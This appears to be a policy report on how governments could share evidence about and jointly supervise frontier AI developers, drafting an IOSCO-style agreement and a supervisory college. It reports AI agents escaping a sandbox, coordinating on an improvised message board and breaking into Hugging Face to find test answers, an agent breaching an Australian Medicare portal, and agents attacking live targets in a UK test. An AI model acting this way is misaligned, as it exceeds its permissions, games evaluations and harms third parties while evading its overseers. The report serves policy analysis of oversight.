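When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, her office announced that large developers would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours and that the state's Department of Financial Services would house a new AI office. That department succeeded the banking regulator that turned BCCI away, and its staff already deal with foreign bank supervisors. Their experience should help, but permission to share a bank's records doesn't automatically cover reports about AI models. Nobody has yet tested how New York would respond to a foreign request.

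The Illinois audits could be more useful to a foreign authority than incident reports, because an auditor may compare the company's statements with its records. But the first audit is more than a year away. A foreign authority would also need to know who receives the full audit and whether the recipient may send it abroad.

### Voluntary testing in Washington

No US federal law or regulation requires AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, as Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin pointed out in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. Bills on incident reporting and oversight of advanced models have stalled in Congress. They may do better in 2027 because the Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, partly due to voters' concerns about AI and data centres.

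The federal government tests models by agreement. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 led to voluntary testing frameworks for certain frontier models, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Tam says the federal framework is for cybersecurity evaluations. The main testing body is CAISSI, a centre in the Commerce Department. Lee and Hedlin put its annual budget at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's institute, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers only one.

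The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading companies signed in September, commits them to finding and fixing safety problems. But Lee and Hedlin note that it adds no duty to notify a regulator and sets no deadlines, and it appears to leave most safety testing to the companies. A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is developing ways to report hacking and other incidents, but it isn't a regulator.

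Federal agencies have general powers that could apply to an AI developer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand documents when it investigates unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the US SAFE WEB Act of 2006, it can share those documents with a foreign law enforcement agency investigating similar conduct and gather evidence on that agency's behalf. For AI developers, this is the closest US equivalent to the SEC's power to help foreign securities regulators.

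A foreign consumer agency that suspected a developer of lying to customers about safety might be able to use this route. It would be much less useful to an authority that only wanted to know how a model had behaved in a test. The MMoU has the same limitation.

### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has considerable technical expertise but no statutory power to demand models, documents or answers from developers. It tests models when developers agree.

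In 2026 Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before release. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, this was a first for a major model and exposed the limits of the voluntary approach. Anthropic broke no law, and it may have had ordinary commercial or practical reasons. But AISI couldn't order the company to submit the model, however important its scientists thought the tests were.

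Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended in September that AISI be given a basis in statute and that an independent body oversee AI. OpenAI has also suggested a central role for AISI in a new system of regulation. The government has been hinting at an AI bill for some time but had not published a consultation when the committee reported.

Without a statute, AISI's ability to share information abroad depends mostly on what developers have agreed to. A company that gives AISI access to an unreleased model will expect the results to stay private, and could stop cooperating if AISI shared them with a foreign government without permission. With permission, AISI can share them quickly because no statute restricts it. This arrangement works best for findings the developer doesn't mind others seeing.

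### China's divided regulators

Chinese authorities have wide powers over technology companies, but no single agency is responsible for AI safety. According to Lee and Hedlin, the Cyberspace Administration, the industry and science ministries, and the state planning commission share most of the work. The Cyberspace Administration recently called for safety testing and protection against loss of control. Along with the planning commission, it has also sent officials into AI laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models.

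Many of China's best AI safety specialists work in private research institutes, which can't require a company to open its most advanced models or internal logs. Some agencies that could make such a demand lack the technical skill to use what they would get. A foreign authority with a question about a Chinese model might therefore need help from several Chinese organisations.

China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A similar rule stopped auditors from sending their working papers to the United States. The government can approve a transfer or share information itself, subject to its secrecy laws, but no general procedure obliges it to help a foreign AI authority.

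EU law requires the Chinese firms that received the European Commission's requests to answer them, but Chinese law may require the firms to ask permission first if the information is in China and Beijing regards the Commission as a law enforcement body. Firms that sell models in Europe have a reason to seek that permission, but a firm with few European customers could leave the market instead.

### What each authority can do

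The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Authority | What it can demand from a frontier developer | Whether it may pass this abroad |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents, other information and access to the model, including its weights | Yes, to a regulatory authority with a suitable confidentiality arrangement |
| California | Short incident reports, and large developers' summaries of risks from internal use | The law names only state bodies and the federal government as recipients |
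| New York | Incident reports, from January 2027 | Untested |
| Illinois | Annual independent audits, from 2028 | Untested |
| US federal government | Nothing under an AI law; documents in FTC and similar investigations | The FTC may help foreign agencies investigate unfair or deceptive practices |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | Depends mainly on what the developer has agreed to |
| Chinese regulators | Potentially a great deal, through several agencies | At the government's discretion and subject to secrecy laws |

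Anyone who wanted the hypothetical developer's logs stored in California in December 2026 would therefore do best to approach the European Commission first. The Commission could demand the logs if they bore on the developer's compliance with EU law, wherever the company stored them. American authorities would have less power to demand them, even though the logs are in the United States.

### The network of testing institutes

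The main forum for government testing bodies began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members, which include Britain, the United States and the EU, work on methods for testing models and sometimes run tests together.

The network can't compel anyone to give it information. Its members mostly exchange scientific information, such as a way to measure whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. This is useful to an authority that wants to run its own tests, and members can share it without revealing a company's secrets.

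One member could in theory share information that developers were compelled to provide, because the European Commission can demand it. But Article 78 would require suitable confidentiality arrangements with the recipients, several of which might not count as regulators. The Commission is more likely to share what it has learned about testing than to hand over a developer's documents.

### The channel between the United States and China

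When Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, their governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Lee and Hedlin called the channel the most concrete result of the meeting, but said its main weakness is that each government first has to get the information from its own companies.

The US government has no federal reporting duty to enforce, so most of what it could share would be information that companies had volunteered. The exception would be incident reports forwarded by California, which developers are legally required to file. It is hard to imagine federal officials sending China anything that revealed a security weakness in an American model. China can compel its companies to provide information, but it has not promised to share it.

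The two governments planned another round of talks for November. It is unclear whether the talks took place or whether either side has used the channel. Such a channel could help in an emergency even if it carried no information that authorities had compelled. If an AI agent running in one country attacked computers in the other, a quick message that the attack wasn't deliberate might stop the second country from retaliating. The sender would need to know only that the attack had happened and that its government hadn't ordered it.

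### The Paris declaration

On 9 November, President Macron of France brought together about fifty participants, including government leaders, AI executives and researchers. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI safety and security. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories agreed to:

- develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models, drawing on the network of institutes
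- publish evaluation results that aren't sensitive, in a standard format and in one public collection
- strengthen early warnings and notices of serious incidents, including cyberattacks and loss of control
- consider creating a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

Developers also promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems and to build in ways of shutting them down. Governments said they would set up confidential channels for whistleblowers.

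BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists six signatory countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. Global News counts Japan among the first endorsers too. The lists may differ because Japan's leader was at the meeting and the declaration remained open to new signatories. Britain's leader and the American treasury secretary also attended, but BetaKit doesn't list Britain as a signatory and reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

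The declaration isn't legally binding, so it doesn't compel companies to share anything. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to its contents but it would never work without regulators to follow up. His criticism is strongest where a company would rather stay silent, because the company decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. The common reporting standards that participants called for would make this decision easier to criticise, but only after someone else had found out about the incident.

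The declaration could still improve on what many governments have now. A country without an AI law could cite OpenAI's and Anthropic's signatures and ask for the same early notice that the European Commission received. The three signatory countries that are EU members can't promise to share information the Commission demands from model providers, because the Commission decides whether to release it.

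The United States, the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries signed a second declaration in November, the San Francisco Declaration, which had a different purpose. The National describes it as a commitment to protect sensitive technology, infrastructure and supply chains, and that description includes no commitment to tell other governments when a model causes harm. The EU is pursuing global AI rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, Virkkunen expects more incidents like the attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face, and warned that such incidents often cross borders.

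## An IOSCO-style agreement for evidence about AI developers

AI authorities have no equivalent of the MMoU, so testing the idea requires drafting one. The record list, admission questions and safeguards below are a hypothetical draft based on IOSCO's text. The draft keeps the MMoU's procedure for requests but changes the kinds of evidence covered, the admission test and how authorities can share evidence.

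### The records a signatory must be able to obtain

Investigators can use records shared under the MMoU to reconstruct a trade. Equivalent records for AI would let them reconstruct what a model did and who was responsible. After a break-in, the victim's server logs may show the commands the server received, but only the developer's records show which model sent them, what task it had, which safeguards were missing and whether anybody noticed.

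| Record | What it should contain | Who keeps it now |
|---|---|---|
| Incident logs | The agent's instructions, actions and outside connections, any alerts, and what staff decided | Developers keep many by choice; EU and Californian law require reports of some incidents |
| Evaluation results | The model version, test conditions and full transcripts, as well as the score | EU law requires providers to document their tests; developers publish selected results |
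| Safety framework and evidence of compliance | The company's promises, and the approvals, exceptions and test reports that show whether it kept them | California requires large developers to publish a framework; most of the evidence is internal |
| Large training runs | Dates, computing power, sources of data and any security failures | The technical documentation required in the EU covers part of this |
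| Internal deployment | Which unreleased models staff use, for what tasks and with what access | Large developers send California summaries of catastrophic risks |

Developers evidently keep detailed incident logs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board and decided not to stop the evaluation. An authority investigating the attack would want that alert, the names of the people who saw it and their reasons for letting the evaluation continue.

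The law mostly requires developers to send reports, which are much shorter than the logs behind them. In September the European Commission confirmed that it had received an OpenAI report about a German wiki that the company's agents had taken over, but would not say when the report arrived, according to Fortune (2026). CTech reported that OpenAI acknowledged there is no established standard for what companies should disclose about such behaviour. Without one, two companies might describe the same event very differently, so a signatory would need the power to demand the underlying log.

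The agreement would also need a rule on how long companies keep logs. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the Australian breach described below, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the evidence by then. Keeping every test log for five years, IOSCO's normal period, might be too expensive. The draft requires companies to keep full logs for one year, and for five years once anyone links them to an incident. One year looks feasible, because OpenAI told Australian legislators in October 2026 that it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)).

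### Questions for applicants

An applicant to the draft agreement would answer ten questions and cite the law behind each answer:

1. Can you compel a developer to produce every record on the list, including records it stores abroad?
2. Can you compel records from others who may hold them, such as cloud companies and outside evaluators?
3. Do these powers cover models that the developer has never released?
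4. Can you use them for a foreign authority when you have no interest of your own and the conduct is lawful in your country?
5. Can you question the developer's staff?
6. Can you send the evidence to a foreign body that tests AI models but does not regulate them?
7. How long must developers keep each record?
8. Which laws on secrecy, trade secrets, exports or national security could stop you?
9. Can you keep foreign evidence from journalists, legislators and the developer's competitors?
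10. Do you have the staff, computers and secure premises to examine the evidence yourself?

The first nine questions mostly adapt IOSCO's questions about national law. The last has no counterpart in IOSCO's screening, which does not cover an applicant's resources. It is included because an official who can read a bank statement may be unable to interpret a model's logs. A verification team could test this ability by giving the applicant an old log and asking what the agent had done.

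No AI authority would clearly pass in December 2026. The European Commission comes closest, but it fails question 4 because it can use its powers only for the purposes of EU law, and it may also fail questions 3, 5 and 6. Britain's AI Security Institute fails question 1 because it can't compel anything.

Australia would fail too, though its government said on 10 November that it would create a regulator and introduce a bill in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists six duties under consideration for developers, including notifying the government rapidly of incidents, allowing independent evaluation of models, and publishing safety frameworks. These duties would give the regulator much of what the record list requires, but none of them concerns evidence for foreign authorities. Unless the bill adds a power covering such evidence, the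 new regulator could fail question 4, as the Commission does.

If the agreement admitted only authorities that already met its requirements, it would open with no members. The MMoU avoided this because many securities regulators already had most of the powers it required. The draft would therefore let a country make requests for three years while it passed the necessary law. But the first full members would be answering requests from countries that couldn't yet answer theirs, and some of those countries might never pass the law.

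### What happened to the Medicare portal

On 23 November the Australian government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the OpenAI breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* builds a timeline from them. The documents show in unusual detail what a foreign government knew about an AI incident and when.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Between about 4am and 5am on 19 June (still 18 June in California), it broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

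OpenAI's security team found the breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and had documented it by 12 August. The company then waited another 29 days, until 2.42am on 10 September Australian time, to email an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public.

According to the email, the model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

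Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for about 36 hours. Its staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the government's digital intelligence agency) and took the portal offline. A briefing written for the responsible minister on 18 September called the breach "low impact" and said it had no regulatory implications. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach the next day.

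A contact list would have removed some of this delay with very little effort. Under the draft, each country would name a contact office for AI incidents, as MMoU signatories do for requests. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, OpenAI's Jason Kwon told the parliamentary committee that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts.

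### Whom Australia could have asked

Australian officials dealt with OpenAI directly. The Signals Directorate contacted the company's Australian team on 16 September and arranged a call with its security staff in San Francisco for the 22nd. Meanwhile, Services Australia checked its own logs to see whether the agent had done only what the email described.

Australia had an independent record for this one portal but much less evidence about other sites. Reuters reported in late September that the agent's breach was one of at least four breaches of Australian government websites. By 10 October OpenAI had given notice of a sixth, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). An Australian official checking for a seventh would have needed either OpenAI's logs or a search of every government server in the country.

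The table shows what would have happened if Australia had asked another authority for those logs in mid-September.

| Whom Australia could have asked | What that body could have compelled | Where the request would have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Logs and access to the model, for the purposes of EU law | The Commission would have needed its own question under EU law, and OpenAI could have argued that the law doesn't cover an unreleased model |
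| California's Office of Emergency Services | A short report of a critical safety incident | The breach injured nobody and probably didn't qualify |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Documents, if it suspected an unfair or deceptive practice | Australia had evidence of a break-in and a late warning, but none of deceived customers |
| US Commerce Department's testing centre | Nothing | OpenAI would have had to agree |
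| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | OpenAI would have had to agree |
| US prosecutors, through a criminal-law treaty | Potentially any relevant record | No Australian criminal investigation existed to support a request |

The criminal route did not get beyond Australia. In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges (Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026). But the federal police later told parliament they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime (HeadTopics, *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*).

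The Commission was the best choice, but even it might have rejected the request, because it can share confidential information only with "regulatory authorities" and Australia had no obvious regulator to sign the letter. Services Australia pays benefits, the Signals Directorate is an intelligence agency and the AI Safety Institute is an advisory body.

### The same request under the draft agreement

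Now suppose that Australia and the United States had both joined the draft agreement, and that an American regulator held all the necessary powers. On 16 September Australia sends a letter that repeats the facts in OpenAI's email and asks for three things:

- the complete log of the Medicare run
- a list of every Australian government address that OpenAI's agents had contacted since November 2025
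- the company's internal records from 12 August to 10 September about whether and when to tell Australia.

The letter also asks the regulator to order OpenAI to preserve its logs. It cites possible breaches of Australia's laws against unauthorised access to computers.

The first item should be easy to get. The American regulator orders OpenAI to produce the log, and the company can't use the agreement to challenge the order. The log could settle a small but important discrepancy. OpenAI's email said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but Edison, in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Edison's account may be wrong, but if it is right, someone needed to change those credentials.

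OpenAI might object that the second item is a fishing expedition, since it covers sites where nobody suspects a breach. The regulator could reasonably allow it after one confirmed breach by the company's agents. But it could not allow the same question about Anthropic, which told the committee it had found nothing similar in "hundreds of millions of transcripts", because a government can't use an evidence agreement to check a reassuring answer without grounds for suspicion.

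The third item would show who decided to wait and why. Internal messages might confirm Kwon's explanation that the company wanted more facts first, or show that staff had worried about publicity. OpenAI would probably withhold its lawyers' advice, and the American regulator would apply American law to decide what the company could withhold.

The request would have helped ministers later, when they had to decide whether OpenAI's account of the breach was complete. It wouldn't have helped Australia repair the portal, because OpenAI had offered supporting evidence in its first email and the portal was offline within six days, whereas a formal request often takes months. Australia also wouldn't have learned of the breach before 10 September, because it had no reason to ask until then.

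### When nobody agrees on what is forbidden

Arden's request in the insider-dealing example concerned conduct that securities laws in nearly all MMoU countries prohibit in some form, though their definitions differ. There is no comparable set of AI offences. Even in Australia, it was unclear whether the agent's unauthorised access was illegal at the time, according to the Associated Press report cited in Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026).

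The difficulty is partly that computer-crime laws usually punish a person who means to break in, but OpenAI's staff had asked for research on medical spending. The government's rapid review recommended that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that doesn't take reasonable steps to stop its model causing harm. Prosecutors would have to show what steps were reasonable, and few courts have had to decide that for an AI agent.

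The MMoU's rule that conduct need not be illegal in both countries isn't enough here, because it still assumes that the requesting country has a relevant law. The best remedy is to let certain events justify a request, whether or not they are offences:

- a model gains access to a computer system without permission
- a model acts outside its assigned task and harms someone, or comes close to doing so
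- a developer gives a government information about safety that may be false
- a developer appears to have broken a published safety commitment.

With this list, Australia could have made its request even if its lawyers disagreed about the criminal law. But the list also puts a weaker limit on what governments can ask for. Developers publish many commitments, some of them vague, and a government that wanted a foreign company's trade secrets could accuse it of breaking one. The draft therefore lets the requested authority demand evidence that the event happened. The requesting government could also use evidence from a request based only on an event for safety work but not for prosecution, unless the requested authority agreed to broader use.

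### Evidence that takes a data centre to read

Evidence about an AI developer can be far larger than Quill's bank statements, which would fit in an envelope. Information Age reported that OpenAI was reviewing around 50 petabytes of data on possible incidents, using about 7,000 specialised processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The US Commerce Department's testing centre has an annual budget of about $15 million, which would fund less than 30 days of that review. OpenAI also used its own AI models to help with the review, so a foreign official who accepted the result would be relying on the company's technology to detect its own failures.

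A random check wouldn't help much. Suppose a company has a million logs, and its review has missed ten break-ins. An authority that reads 10,000 logs chosen at random has only about a 10% chance of finding any of the break-ins.

The requesting authority would do better to ask a narrower question. The requested authority could have the company search all its logs for connections to Australian government addresses, which is simple and needs no AI model. If that produced 2,000 logs, a small team could read them all. The authority could supervise the search on the company's computers and make the company pay for the processing, as regulators often make firms bear the cost of producing records.

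This method would miss an agent that reached an Australian site through somebody else's computer. This could well happen, since OpenAI's agents got into other companies' systems on their way to Hugging Face. The requesting authority would also depend on an official in another country to notice anything odd. The draft lets the authority send an expert to watch and suggest further searches, much as Arden's investigator could suggest questions for a witness in Belmar.

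### Evidence that is dangerous to copy

Securities regulators worry about leaks mainly because they can harm people's privacy or a firm's business, but a leaked AI record could help somebody attack a hospital. The most dangerous item is a model's weights, since anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards and nobody can recall the copy. Some test results are almost as sensitive. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the American testing centre found two new weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The centre built an attack that got past the product's protections about half the time. Until OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, a full report would have shown attackers how to exploit them.

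The draft agreement therefore bars signatories from sending weights abroad and offers three substitutes for transferring other hazardous material.

| Method | How it would work | What the requesting authority loses |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection on the requested authority's premises | Its expert reads the records in a secure room and takes away only notes that officials have checked | It has no copy to search again or use in court, and it must be able to spare an expert |
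| Tests run on its behalf | It writes the questions or tasks, and the requested authority runs them on the model and returns the results | It can't see whether the test was set up properly or easily follow a surprising result |
| Summary of findings | The requested authority answers specific questions in writing | It has to trust another official's judgement and may not know what to ask next |

Inspection is the best of the three for finding out what happened. Australia's expert could have read the Medicare log in a secure room in Washington and compared it with the server log from Canberra. But as with the PCAOB's inspections in China, the expert can't easily tell whether somebody removed a page beforehand.

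A digital fingerprint would help with part of this problem. It is a short code computed from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file. If OpenAI had to record each log's fingerprint when it created the log, the Australian expert could check that nobody had edited the log since. An Australian court could later confirm that a document released to it was the one the expert had read. But a fingerprint can't show that the company logged everything.

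Tests are better for finding out whether a model could do the same thing again, but they can also cause the harm they are meant to investigate. The UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. If a requested authority ran a test for Australia and the agent attacked a company in a third country, both governments would have to explain the attack. The draft requires the requested authority to run such tests on computers with no connection to the internet, which makes them safer but less realistic.

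A summary is the fastest and safest option, and a government that would never release a log might agree to provide a summary. In the Medicare case, a signed statement of whether the agent took any credentials would have been useful. It would be much less useful in a dispute between the two governments, because it would come from the company's home country.

### When the national interest is the reason to refuse

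The MMoU lets an authority refuse a request on national-interest grounds. Those grounds rarely matter for an ordinary investor's brokerage account, but they often will for the records of a frontier AI developer. Such a developer may supply the armed forces, and its lead over foreign competitors is a matter of national policy. Its models can also find weaknesses in other countries' computer systems, so intelligence agencies have an interest in records of what the models can do.

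Trade disputes could make cooperation harder. OpenAI and Anthropic want changes to Australia's copyright law, and the government has refused to exempt them, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. An American official who received an Australian request for evidence during that dispute might suspect that Australia wanted something to bargain with.

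Removing this ground for refusal would be pointless, since the governments that matter most would not sign. The draft instead makes refusal more awkward:

- A minister or the head of the authority must sign it.
- It may cover only the sensitive parts of a request.
- The authority must offer an inspection or a summary in place of whatever it withholds.
- The signatories publish how many requests each country received and refused every year.

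The last rule would go further than IOSCO, which doesn't publish refusals. A minister can still sign a refusal for every request. The United States could also stay out of the agreement because its refusals would be listed each year.

This kind of agreement is harder to make work for AI developers because requests would be less reciprocal. Securities regulators such as the SEC both send and receive many requests, which gives them a reason to cooperate. Most requests about frontier developers would go to the United States, and some to China, but neither country would often need a developer's records from Australia. Australia could offer server logs from the victims of attacks, which American investigators might want. Frontier models might also be trained in Australia, and it would have more to offer if developers began to keep important records there.

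### Is a request the right tool?

A victim can't ask about a breach it doesn't know about, and Australia didn't know until OpenAI's email. The draft would therefore strengthen the MMoU's duty to offer information without a request. An authority that received an incident report naming a foreign victim would have to tell the victim's government within two working days. This would not have helped in June or July, when OpenAI hadn't noticed the breach. It could have saved Australia most of the 29 days from 12 August, but only if American law had required OpenAI to report the breach promptly.

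There might be too many warnings to handle well. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. An authority that received all of those warnings might miss a serious one, much as Services Australia overlooked the email for a day and a half.

An agreement would still be useful if Australia made developers report to it directly, as its planned law would. Direct reporting is faster than any request under an agreement, and Australia should not wait for an agreement before requiring it. But it leaves the government relying on the company's own account, and an Australian regulator would struggle to enforce a demand for logs held in California against a company that fought it. The two methods work best together, because the developer's report gives Australia the facts it needs to write a precise request.

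The most difficult objection is that sharing evidence across borders could make companies less candid. Companies tell governments a lot voluntarily. By October OpenAI was monitoring its training in real time, and it told New South Wales about a further breach within 48 hours. If foreign prosecutors could later obtain every log behind such a warning, the company's lawyers might advise it to record and disclose less. Australia's review identified the same risk at home and recommended exploring protections for developers that report promptly, modelled on existing "Limited Use" rules that restrict what agencies may do with information from companies about cyber incidents.

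The draft could extend that protection abroad. A signatory that received a voluntary report from another could not use the report itself to punish the company, but could still request the underlying records through the usual process. Some guilty companies would benefit, because a report might reveal which records to request and also make them harder to use. That seems acceptable where nobody would otherwise have discovered the incident. It is harder to justify for a company that, like OpenAI in August, already knows what its agent has done and hasn't yet told the victim, so the draft limits the protection to reports made within a few days of discovery.

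## Home, host and college arrangements for an AI developer

An evidence agreement only helps a government that already has an incident to ask about. Bank supervisors avoid this limit by watching a bank continuously. A home supervisor oversees the whole group, and host supervisors compare what they know in a college. Several writers want to supervise frontier AI developers in a similar way. The attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of the idea because OpenAI has published a detailed chronology of it.

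### Who wants to borrow from banking

Proposals for international AI bodies predate the current laws. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a 2023 paper by Lewis Ho and colleagues, compared four options: an expert commission, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to widen access, and a joint safety research project. The paper is now mainly of historical interest, and the proposals of 2026 borrow more directly from finance.

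In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation, Stauffacher (2026) argues that banking after 2008 is a closer match for AI than civil aviation, the usual comparison. He says governments agreed on shared standards for the banks whose failure would endanger the whole system and left the rest of banking regulation national. He wants binding rules only for AI models that used at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations in training and have shown capabilities well beyond earlier models. That is ten to a hundred times the amount of training computation at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Below that tier, countries would cooperate voluntarily on testing and incident reports and otherwise make their own rules.

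The financial precedent is looser than Stauffacher suggests. The Basel Committee's standards for the largest banks aren't legally binding, and its capital rules also cover many smaller international banks. The binding core he proposes would therefore be new rather than copied from finance.

Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) focuses on models that developers use internally. Mehta thinks companies often discover a danger without acting on it, and that reviewing models one at a time misses dangers building up across the industry. Under his plan, testers and developers would send reports in a standard format to a government coordinator, which would pass them to expert groups with responses prepared in advance. Each country would have its own coordinator, and mutual recognition agreements would link them.

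Mehta also adapts Basel's idea that riskier loans require more capital. One of his measures estimates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

damage potential = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1. Suppose two models each used 100 units of compute. A public assistant with autonomy of 0.4 and reach of 0.9 scores 36, while a more autonomous research model confined to a test environment, with autonomy of 0.9 and reach of 0.05, scores 4.5. Higher scores would bring stricter isolation, more audits and slower deployment. Mehta foresees that a confined model might look too safe, so he sets a minimum value for reach and has the coordinator recalculate the score whenever reach changes. But someone has to notice the change first, and in July OpenAI took days to notice that its agents had reached the internet.

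Another of his measures counts the hours experts have spent trying to make a model misbehave, weighted by their independence and access. With his illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by an independent team count as 1,000 if the team has full access, but as 200 if it uses the public interface.

Mehta acknowledges that the comparison has limits. An auditor can check whether a bank's accounts balance, but there is no similar check on claims about a model's abilities. Markets don't continuously reprice a developer's risk, and no central bank can step in after a model has spread. He also concedes that his ratios might look rigorous without measuring much, and proposes that governments test them in pilots first. That is a reasonable approach, but until those tests are done, a host supervisor has little reason to accept a good score as proof that a developer is safe.

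Bennett, who writes about online safety, draws a more modest lesson from Basel. Countries ban different content, but many now require the same procedures, such as risk assessments and audits. Regulators could agree on when companies do the assessments and how to judge them, so that complying in one country would help a company comply in the others. He thinks common standards would have limited value unless regulators also exchanged intelligence, as competition and data protection authorities already do.

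*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post by Wills for the research organisation GovAI, comes closest to describing a home supervisor. It proposes a law that would forbid companies to train models above a certain size unless they submitted to supervision. Officials could read internal documents, sit in on meetings, question staff at every level, delay a release and, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Wills accepts that officials might become too friendly with companies that pay much higher salaries, use their discretion arbitrarily, or attract hackers looking for the companies' secrets. His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, would allow this kind of supervision only where no other regulation can do the job, and concludes that frontier AI meets that condition.

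### A college for one developer

These proposals concentrate on standards and powers, so the college still needs to be designed. The example here is again the hypothetical Californian developer, assuming Congress has created a federal AI supervisor with the powers Wills describes.

| Member | Place in the college | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| US federal AI supervisor | Chair and home supervisor | Inspections at head office, and power to stop a test or a release |
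| European Commission | Core | Power to demand documents and test models on the EU market |
| UK AI Security Institute | Core | Staff who can test models and interpret the results |
| Australia, Canada, Ireland, Japan, Singapore and other hosts | Wider college | Reports of harm to local users and computer systems |

Revenue would be a poor guide to which countries belong in the college, just as asset size was a poor guide to Bosnia's place in UniCredit's. A small country might bring the developer almost no revenue but run its hospitals and tax office on one of the developer's models. The home supervisor should therefore invite any country that depends heavily on the developer, and any country whose systems the developer's agents have entered.

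A bank's core college may meet in person only once a year. That is too slow for an AI developer, since eight weeks passed between the first successful escape by OpenAI's agents on 26 May and the company's public announcement on 21 July. The core members would need a monthly call, two in-person meetings a year, and an emergency call within a day of a serious incident. The wider college could join every third monthly call.

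Before each call, the home supervisor would circulate:

- a list of the models that the developer is training or using internally, with the systems each can reach
- new safety test results, including who ran the tests and how much access they had
- every known case in which a model got round a restriction, even if staff treated it as an ordinary outage
- exceptions to the company's safety framework and the name of whoever approved them
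- releases planned for the next three months
- its own inspection findings and orders.

It would withhold model weights and details of unpatched software flaws. Core members could read some of this material in a secure room, as under the draft evidence agreement.

Each call would begin with the incidents, then move to news from the hosts. The Australian member, for example, might report that a government website had received strange traffic from the developer's addresses. The company's head of safety would then join to explain the planned releases and answer questions. After the company left, the members would agree on what to ask next, and the home supervisor would send the questions in a single list.

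The developer would benefit too. OpenAI said in September that it was working with dozens of regulatory agencies around the world, PYMNTS reported. A common questionnaire, with one risk assessment that several authorities accept, would save the company work and make it harder for it to give two governments different answers.

The college would also need a smaller crisis group that included national cybersecurity agencies, because AI supervisors can't repair a hacked server. The home supervisor would convene the group as soon as it suspected that AI agents were operating outside the developer's control.

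### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off the usual safeguards and confined the agents to an isolated environment called a sandbox. Some agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local.

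The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs got past their internet restrictions | An OpenAI team, which saw some of this at about that time |
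| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the research network | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
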